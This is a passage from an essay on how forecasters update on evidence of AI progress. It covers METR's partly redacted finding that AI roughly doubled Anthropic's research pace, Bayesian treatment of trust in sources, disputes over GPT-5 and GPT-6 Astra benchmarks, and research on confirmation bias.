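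That interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. With other methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent jump, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

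Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two weaknesses that METR itself acknowledged: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5 with the same recent data.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement within the team.

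METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI) explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think they were the reason it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

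In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate was double the one they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and wasn't confident in its latest view.

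### How much a redacted finding is worth

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

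Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the public knows what METR concluded but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Publishing the hidden material might not have settled the matter. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it into an overall picture.

Bayes' rule can account for this sort of doubt. Suppose a reader thinks that a sound assessment had a 40% chance of producing a finding like METR's if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, and a 4% chance if it hasn't (the numbers are illustrative). The likelihood ratio is then 10.

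Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the finding is an artefact, produced by a quirk of the index or a misreading of the hidden evidence. She thinks an artefact would look like this with probability 0.3 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of seeing the finding if AI has doubled the pace is then

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37

and if it hasn't,

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.118

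This doubt lowers the likelihood ratio from 10 to about 3. If she started at 20%, she should update to 44%, not the 71% that complete trust would justify.

Stronger hidden evidence wouldn't help her much. If a sound assessment could never have produced this finding without a real doubling, the 0.04 would become zero, but the ratio would still be only 0.37/0.09, or about 4. She needs a reason to think an artefact is less likely, such as a second evaluator reaching the same answer from different data.

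The finding should also change how much she trusts the source. She began with a 30% chance that it was an artefact and should now raise that to 53%, since an artefact would explain a result she had thought unlikely. A reader who trusted the assessment equally but started out 75% sure of the doubling should stay at about 29%. The two readers therefore disagree about METR's reliability after the finding, although they agreed about it before. An onlooker could easily mistake the first reader's new suspicion for an excuse, but she has only applied the rule.

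The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. This is a reason to distrust Anthropic's public figures, but for understatement rather than exaggeration, so the distrust should raise a reader's estimate.

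### A finding that the AI Futures model had nearly ruled out

The AI Futures Project had published its latest forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of its model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, a figure five months ahead of their own AI 2027 scenario. The 1.7 can be derived from progress being 1.9 times as fast overall, which is an extra 0.9. If 80% of that extra is due to AI, AI contributes about 0.7.

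The group then moved its forecasts much earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027, and they named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

The size of this jump isn't a sign of error. Suppose someone gives SAR in 2027 a 15% chance and would go to 60% on seeing a finding that she considers 4% likely. If the finding doesn't appear, the expected-evidence rule requires her to drop only to about 13%. She could have read many evaluators' reports, lowering her estimate slightly each time, before one raised it by 45 points.

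Lifland and colleagues calculated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, measured as "research taste" (judgement about which research to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
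| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing AI Futures model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In the last method, the modellers simulate many possible futures, keep only those in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and take the forecast date from them. This is a legitimate way to condition on evidence, but it treats METR's estimate as certain. Someone with the 30% doubt described above would have to combine this forecast with her old one. The modellers had also considered futures like these very unlikely. When they added the requirement that the speed-up was 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

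The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. One method relies directly on staff estimates of the kind METR considered very weak, though it gives the latest date.

The group published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and said it had reached no strong conclusions about why its model had been wrong. The reason affects the size of the update, because a low probability counts against a model only if some rival model gave a higher one. If a rival had given the November finding 20%, the finding would favour the rival by about 5 to 1, and the rival might then forecast better than the surviving runs of the old model.

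### Why Mowshowitz made only a minor update

Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the results hadn't surprised him. He made minor updates towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks because he had already made the major ones. He thought people now making large updates were probably right to do so, but that their need to update so much showed they had made a mistake earlier. AI companies had been saying for months that their internal information pointed to short timelines, and he wondered why anyone had expected that information to look different.

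His smaller update mostly reflects a different prior. With the likelihood ratio of about 3 worked out above, someone who had put 90% on a doubling of Anthropic's pace should rise to 97%, while someone at 20% should rise to 44%. After updating, his probability for SAR in 2027 was apparently only a little lower than that of the people who moved most.

Mowshowitz's charge that the others should have updated earlier is harder to judge. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. But their surprise doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, since things with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. The AI Futures forecasts also dated from August, before Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card. Mowshowitz's complaint therefore applies best to the six weeks between that card and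 METR's report, when anyone who trusted the card should have made most of their update.

Readers who distrusted the card had a reason to wait, because it gave a company's estimate of its own progress and METR had previously found Anthropic's evidence on this subject inadequate. Outsiders with access to the data then reached a similar conclusion, which gave the estimate independent support. Mowshowitz trusted the companies sooner and this time was closer to METR's eventual answer, but one case can't establish whether trusting them sooner is the better habit.

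The public record also lacked data that METR had on three newer internal models, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that people who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos had been a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, which was a reasonable view without the internal scores. Adding the newest results raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model.

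### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and saw only the public version, but she reacted much more strongly than Mowshowitz. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up human researchers by much more than a factor of two.

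Cotra's argument starts from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each factor used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

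speed-up of algorithms = √(speed-up of labour × increase in experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, the last term is 1, and making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to around 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new idea takes more work.

The result is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, as Cotra notes. But the result depends heavily on the equal weights. With equal weights, Anthropic would need about 6 times the labour for a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms. It would need less than 4 times if labour counts for 70% of research output, and about 21 times if labour counts for 30%. (These figures leave out the adjustment for harder ideas.) The weights are an auxiliary belief, and METR's report doesn't determine them.

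Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out a condition for a large update. It used "4x" strictly, to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. It called this very unlikely, but said that believing it would radically shorten the author's timelines. Cotra's inferred figure of 10 is well above that bar. Anyone who accepted the condition in advance now has to either shorten their timeline a lot or find a fault in the inference from METR's measurement to Cotra's figure, which has several steps that could be wrong.

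### OpenAI's smaller figures

Thirteen days after METR's report, OpenAI published its own data, which seem to show a much smaller acceleration. Progress on its internal version of the capabilities index is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier, compared with METR's figure of 90% for Anthropic. The comparison is rough, since the indexes differ, the periods overlap and OpenAI's figure isn't relative to its own earlier rate. Still, someone who expected every leading company to have doubled its pace should find 17% disappointing.

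OpenAI also asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. Cotra's formula converts these answers into a speed-up. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents multiply labour by about 1.7 and make research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies a speed-up of about 1.2 times. For Anthropic's figure of 12, the same formula gives about 3.5 times.

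Anthropic may be further ahead, or its staff may have answered a vaguer question more generously. People asked to give up colleagues probably think harder than people answering a poll on Slack. But neither survey measured research output, so the gap between 1.3 and 3.5 is mostly a reason to give both surveys little weight.

There is more agreement about what the agents can't yet do. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra models. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was mainly helping researchers rather than contributing fully autonomously. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. In September,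 OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

Naam objects that OpenAI's agents work reliably only on much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends suggest, and his objection also applies to METR's finding. If he is right, METR may have correctly measured a doubling on well-specified tasks even though progress on ordinary research work has sped up much less. He and the AI Futures group hold different auxiliary beliefs about how much progress an index point represents outside the tests, so a more precise value of AECI wouldn't settle their disagreement.

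A sceptic can also point to how much more the companies are spending on agents and using them. At OpenAI, the work agents did per researcher each day grew elevenfold, from half of an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days, and the median researcher's spending on them rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but running agents takes compute too. An acceleration bought this way is still due to AI, but it will continue only while spending grows or the agents improve enough to make up for flat spending.

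### Faster automation and an intelligence explosion

Some of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different events. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until it produces superintelligence.

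For an explosion, each round of improvement has to lead to a bigger one, even without more computing power. Davidson follows the loop from more capable AI to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to more capable AI. Suppose a 10% gain in capability gives 20% more labour, which adds 10% to total effort, which yields a 9% gain in capability. The loop fades. If the same first gain gave 25% more labour, the last figure would be just over 11%, and the loop would grow. (The numbers are illustrative, not his.)

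He thinks METR's report is strong evidence about the step from capability to labour, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large increase in useful labour. He thinks it is weaker evidence about the step from labour to effort. Research had roughly doubled in speed and a shortage of computing power had not stopped it, which counts against the most severe bottleneck theories he had seen economists endorse. But he always considered a bottleneck more plausible at a later stage, which nobody has reached. Some good algorithms may also be recognisable only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if computing power stopped growing.

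Davidson points out that if AI labour didn't cause most of the recent speed-up, then progress must have been easier to make than people thought. Sceptics can overlook that this also strengthens the loop, at its last step, from effort back to capability. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one step, even if they doubt METR's 80%. They can avoid this only by denying the speed-up, for example because they think the baseline was too low.

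The argument over whether Anthropic had crossed its own safety threshold also depends partly on definitions. The company's policy sets the line at twice the *fastest* sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as the plausible cause. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the line, while Anthropic said it "may imminently" do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimates are so close to 2 that a small difference in the baseline is enough to change the answer.

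### Where bias could have entered

Different priors explain much of the gap between Mowshowitz's reaction and the AI Futures group's. Naam disagrees with that group about what benchmarks measure, and Davidson's moderate and strong updates concern different events. These differences can arise without bias, but bias may still have contributed, since a forecaster may have reached a prior or an auxiliary belief by bad reasoning long before November.

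The most likely error among readers who updated a lot is counting the same evidence more than once. A reader could take the AECI trend, the 12 from the staff polls and Anthropic's automation figures as three separate confirmations, but all of them come from inside one company. Revenue is an imperfect outside check, because the combined total can speed up without any company growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows the combined revenue of frontier companies (without Google's Gemini) growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

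Suppose someone hardly changed their timeline and dismissed the report because of its redactions. There would be reason to suspect bias if they would have happily quoted the report, with the same evidence missing, had METR found a speed-up of 1.1 times instead of 1.9. The same is true of a forecaster who shortened her timeline after the 1.9 result but would have blamed the redactions for a result of 1.1.

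The AI Futures group had at least published a probability, so others can check its reaction. It had considered a speed-up of 1.7 times very unlikely, and when METR reported one that large, it revised its forecast substantially and in the right direction. Whether it revised too far depends on how likely it thought METR was to be wrong and how much of the 2027 forecast came from other evidence. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell bias from an honest difference in how much to trust METR.

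## Confirmation bias in reading AI releases

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Someone shows it if they dismiss METR's report because of its redactions but would have quoted an equally redacted report that found no speed-up. Greenwald (1986) grouped many separate psychological findings under the term, and took them to show that people's first hypotheses have "a decided advantage" in their later judgements.

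Some confirmation bias occurs before anyone reads a result. People who doubt that AI is progressing may follow those who post chatbots' mistakes, while people who expect rapid progress may follow those who post record scores (selective search). When they read a result, they may judge it sound or flawed depending on whether it supports their view (biased assimilation). Months later, they may remember their correct predictions about releases better than their wrong ones (selective memory).

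Readers can search selectively within a single document. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI systems might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. It also describes a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers thought the tools were helping. A reader could quote either finding accurately and leave out the other.

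A strong prior differs from confirmation bias, though the two can look similar from outside. Suppose a forecaster is 95% confident of a hypothesis and sees evidence three times as likely if she is wrong. Her odds fall from 19:1 to 6.3:1, which leaves her at 86%. She is still confident, but she has given the evidence its full weight. A biased reader gives evidence more weight when it fits what she already believes. Two equally good studies with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 should cancel out. But if readers accept only the study that supports their view, one who starts at 75% rises to 90%, and one who starts at 25% falls to 10%.

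(A prior can also justify some extra doubt about an unwelcome source, as it did for the reader who found METR's result surprising.)

### The death-penalty experiment

In their 1979 experiment, which Jern and colleagues later reexamined, Lord, Ross and Lepper used two invented studies of the death penalty that reached opposite conclusions. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read a card giving the result of one study and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their views. The students then read a card describing the study's method and the objections to it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated all this with the other study.

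The psychologists varied which method went with which conclusion, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the results. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) later repeated the experiment and reprinted the original average ratings.

| | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
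| Reported change in support for the death penalty, after both | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters, after both | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group thought the study that agreed with it was the better one, and said that reading both had strengthened its views.

The students' first reactions were more reasonable. After seeing only the result of the study that favoured the death penalty, opponents said they had moved 0.4 points towards it. After reading about the method and the objections, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points away. Supporters reversed in the same way over the study with the opposite result, apparently because the details had given both groups something to object to.

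*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. A long system card gives someone who wants to object plenty of material. But the early movement mostly disappeared when Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment, so it may have been a fluke of a small sample.

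### What later experiments found

The finding that people rate studies more highly when they agree with the results has held up well. Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online. Supporters rated the quality of the study that favored their view 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher.

The claim that mixed evidence pushes people's opinions further apart has held up much worse. The 1979 students only reported how much their views had changed. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may well report feeling surer, yet mark the same point on an opinion scale as she did a month ago. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and on the death penalty they also found polarization in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured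 opinions before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, were slightly less dismissive and called genuine polarization an infrequent result of reading mixed evidence.

The original experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody can tell what they would have reported after reading something else.

For their preprint *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock recruited about 680 people with clear views on the death penalty and randomly assigned them to read two studies on whether it deters crime. Some people read two studies that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, some read one of each, and the rest read at least one inconclusive study. Reading two studies for deterrence instead of two against it raised people's belief in deterrence by about one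 point on a seven-point scale. The effect was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

Their design also allows a direct test of the 1979 claim that mixed evidence polarizes. If the claim is right, opponents who read one study on each side should believe less in deterrence than opponents who read two inconclusive ones. Instead, they believed in it slightly more, by 0.3 points, and the difference among supporters was about the same.

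Two more experiments gave similar results. In one, about 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of an increase who watched two videos against it proposed a wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video on each side. The other, on gun control, surveyed a national sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most effects were tiny, but evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections, including several to participant counts, but none changes a conclusion.

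These are averages, and Guess and Coppock accept that a few people could have moved the wrong way without showing up in them. The topics may not have mattered enough to the participants, either. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a later experiment in which researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. They did find polarization, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. (Arguments about AI on social media often are.)

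Biased assimilation is the part of the 1979 result that has held up. People judge congenial evidence to be better evidence, but on average they still move towards uncongenial evidence. None of these studies tested AI forecasters, but if forecasters behave like the participants, a strong release should move sceptics and enthusiasts in the same direction, even as they argue about how good the test was. When both sides instead announce that a release has proved them right, they are giving self-reports of how their views changed, as the 1979 students did. Probabilities written down before and after the release would be better evidence of that change.

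### How people judged GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, people had used the name since GPT-4 to mean the next generation of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had encouraged high hopes. He compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD.

GPT-5 disappointed many people. Transformer's newsletter the next day, *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, quotes François Fleuret of Meta, who saw a "plateau", and Gary Marcus, who saw "diminishing returns". In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus wrote that "AGI 2027" was becoming more remote by the day. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, thought the model seemed "just fine" when many had hoped for a leap. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people moved their timelines later.

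The measurements were much less dramatic. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at a record 2 hours 17 minutes, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend". Epoch AI found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The smaller second multiple does not indicate a slowdown, because the gap between models was also shorter, at 29 months rather than 34. The horizon doubled about every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

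GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about three points above OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year would predict a gain of about four points over the 16 weeks between those releases. Measured from o3-pro, released in June, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of the trend. The scores are too uncertain for either departure from the trend to mean much. Epoch AI also included later models when fitting the trend, so nobody had it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

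A reader could therefore reach almost any verdict by choosing what to compare.

| Yardstick | GPT-5's result | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), against xAI's Grok 4 | 10% against 16% | Worse than a rival's month-old model |
| 80% time horizon, against the previous record | 25 minutes against 20 | A small step |
| 50% time horizon, against o3 | 137 minutes against 92 | A solid step |
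| 50% time horizon, against GPT-4 | 25 times as long | An enormous step |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | First of 136 models at release | The best available |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives the ARC-AGI-2 scores and the ranking, and tdko gives the 80% figures in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that journalists compared GPT-5 with rivals released within the previous few months, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older systems. A *New Scientist* article had said that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks. When asked for examples, its writer named MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. GPT-4's score left only 14 points to gain, so no later model could have matched its 42-point improvement.

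Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark gains, by contrast, is biased toward large gains. Epoch AI deliberately favoured tests on which the earlier model had struggled, which leave the most room for improvement. It calls its approach naive and the exercise subjective.

Obsolete also reports what looks like selective quotation. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, saying that people would naturally focus on applications more than on AGI. It left out his next point, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and updated the article after he complained. By then, officials in Washington were also drawing conclusions from the launch.

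Someone could lengthen a timeline without being biased. Greenblatt lengthened his because progress in 2025, though faster than before, fell short of the very fast pace he had thought plausible. He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about one half.

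He also gave the steps behind the change. He thought there was only about a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days and he expected it to double every 170. Getting from there to automated research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research would take some months beyond that. He acknowledged that steady progress in 2025 made the long-term trend more trustworthy, but found this too weak to reverse his conclusion.

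Since most of this rests on the whole of 2025, his update is poor evidence that GPT-5 itself was a disappointment. Readers can at least dispute each step. (He stated the January probabilities in August, so they have to trust his memory of them.)

Much of the argument was about computing power. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, said that each GPT generation up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power for its initial training as the last, and that GPT-5 hadn't. If so, the launch hardly tested whether another hundredfold increase would work. Transformer's writer, who had first called the release "surprisingly incremental", decided on this basis that he had been too hasty. His explanation came after the result, which is a reason for suspicion, but it rests on a factual claim by someone in a position to know. Greenblatt instead argued from similar facts that if OpenAI had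 chosen not to train a much larger model, it probably expected a weak return from doing so.

### When the choice of yardstick is principled

A yardstick chosen after the result is worth much less than one chosen before it. Suppose a writer has six to choose from. If progress is on trend, each has a 30% chance of making a release look disappointing, and if progress has stalled, each has a 70% chance. (The numbers are illustrative, and I treat the six as independent.)

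One disappointing result on a yardstick named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, in favour of a stall. But a writer who checks all six yardsticks and reports whichever one disappoints has an 88% chance of finding at least one disappointing result if progress is on trend, and a 99.9% chance if it has stalled. That reduces the likelihood ratio to 1.13, so the article should barely change readers' estimates. The same applies to a company choosing which records to put in its launch post.

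Marcus does fairly well by this standard. In *GPT-5*, he checked the model for weaknesses he had already written about: trouble following the rules of chess, which he had criticised in June, and trouble generating images of objects with the right parts, which he and Ernest Davis had discussed the previous December. He also reported that GPT-5 answered several of his first questions correctly, and admitted that he had wrongly expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable.

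The error reports he cites from other people are weaker evidence. He wrote that he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding lots of ridiculous mistakes. With so many people looking, they were nearly certain to find some whether progress was fast or slow. If the chance of finding them was 95% on a short timeline and 99% on a long one, the mistakes should have lowered a 20% forecast of a short timeline to just over 19%.

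It also matters whether people keep using a measure once it counts against their view. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 96%. Anyone who counted GPT-5's 10% as evidence for long timelines should count the 96% as evidence for shorter ones, unless they had said beforehand why a high score would mean less. The same applies to people who favor METR's graph. One commenter in tdko's thread pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was far below the fastest curve in the AI 2027 forecast, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. An enthusiast can't fairly answer that by switching to the 50% horizon, because the forecast had already used the 80% horizon.

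A harder case came in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The two scores came from different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so the model could reuse earlier work.

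The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and called the benchmark saturated. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower figure first. Either figure can be right, depending on the question. The adapter score is reasonable for judging what a customer can do with OpenAI's full system, but comparing models from different companies requires a harness that treats them alike.

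The comparison that spread most widely, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, had no such justification, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made this comparison without the warning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI's preference for its own harness was only partly principled, though it was not invented for Astra's launch. OpenAI had made the case for the harness on 29 July, five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had therefore chosen the harness before Astra's result, but after Sol's low scores, which it said had "puzzled" it. The choice would look more principled if OpenAI kept using that harness for a model that did badly on it, or for a rival that did better.

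People also favor some kinds of evidence over others. The commentator Richard Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology, writes that people who share his view prefer market indicators, while those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Each preference has some justification, since investors lose money when they are wrong and insiders see systems before anyone else does.

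Each camp's view of AI also supports its choice of source. If AI is ordinary, insiders are probably exaggerating, and if it is about to transform everything, markets are probably slow to recognize it. This circular reasoning can keep a person from learning anything for years. Hanania could avoid it by naming a market movement that would shorten his timeline, and his opponents could do so by saying how much they would lengthen theirs if insiders became less excited.

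### Considering the opposite

The psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy in much the same setting as the death-penalty experiment. They suspected that people misjudge evidence because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments covered how people assimilate evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, others got materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and a third group was told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

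Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair did. This makes sense if biased people already think they are being fair, since an instruction to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. The technique may also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against a suggested number reduced its influence on experts' estimates.

Readers can test their reaction to a model launch by keeping the test the same and imagining the opposite score. A sceptic might want to dismiss METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He should imagine that METR had used the same tasks and found GPT-5 worse than o3. If he would have quoted that result, the tidiness of the tasks isn't what bothers him. He can keep the objection, but he then has to treat METR's measurements as weak evidence whichever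 way they point. An enthusiast who dismisses the 10% on ARC-AGI-2 because the puzzles are artificial should ask whether she would have raised that objection to a score of 60%.

Some objections do apply more to one result than to the other. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, argued that formal tests concentrate on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps models most, so they may exaggerate overall progress. If he is right, a high score should be discounted more than a low one. But his reason for expecting an error in that direction doesn't depend on GPT-5's score.

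The experiments on this technique come from general psychology, and they show only that it reduced bias more than asking people to be fair did. The technique doesn't help a forecaster decide how large an update should be. It also works only on evidence that someone has already seen, so it does little about selective search. To correct that, the sceptic would have had to read METR's time-horizon results in August 2025, and the enthusiast the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

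## Motivated reasoning and the stakes forecasters hold

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, whatever one believed before. A sceptic who imagines that a benchmark score had gone the other way may discover that he has been favouring evidence for what he already believes, but he won't learn whether he also wants it to be true. People often accuse each other of motivated reasoning after an AI announcement, since many commentators have money, careers or reputations that depend on how fast AI advances.

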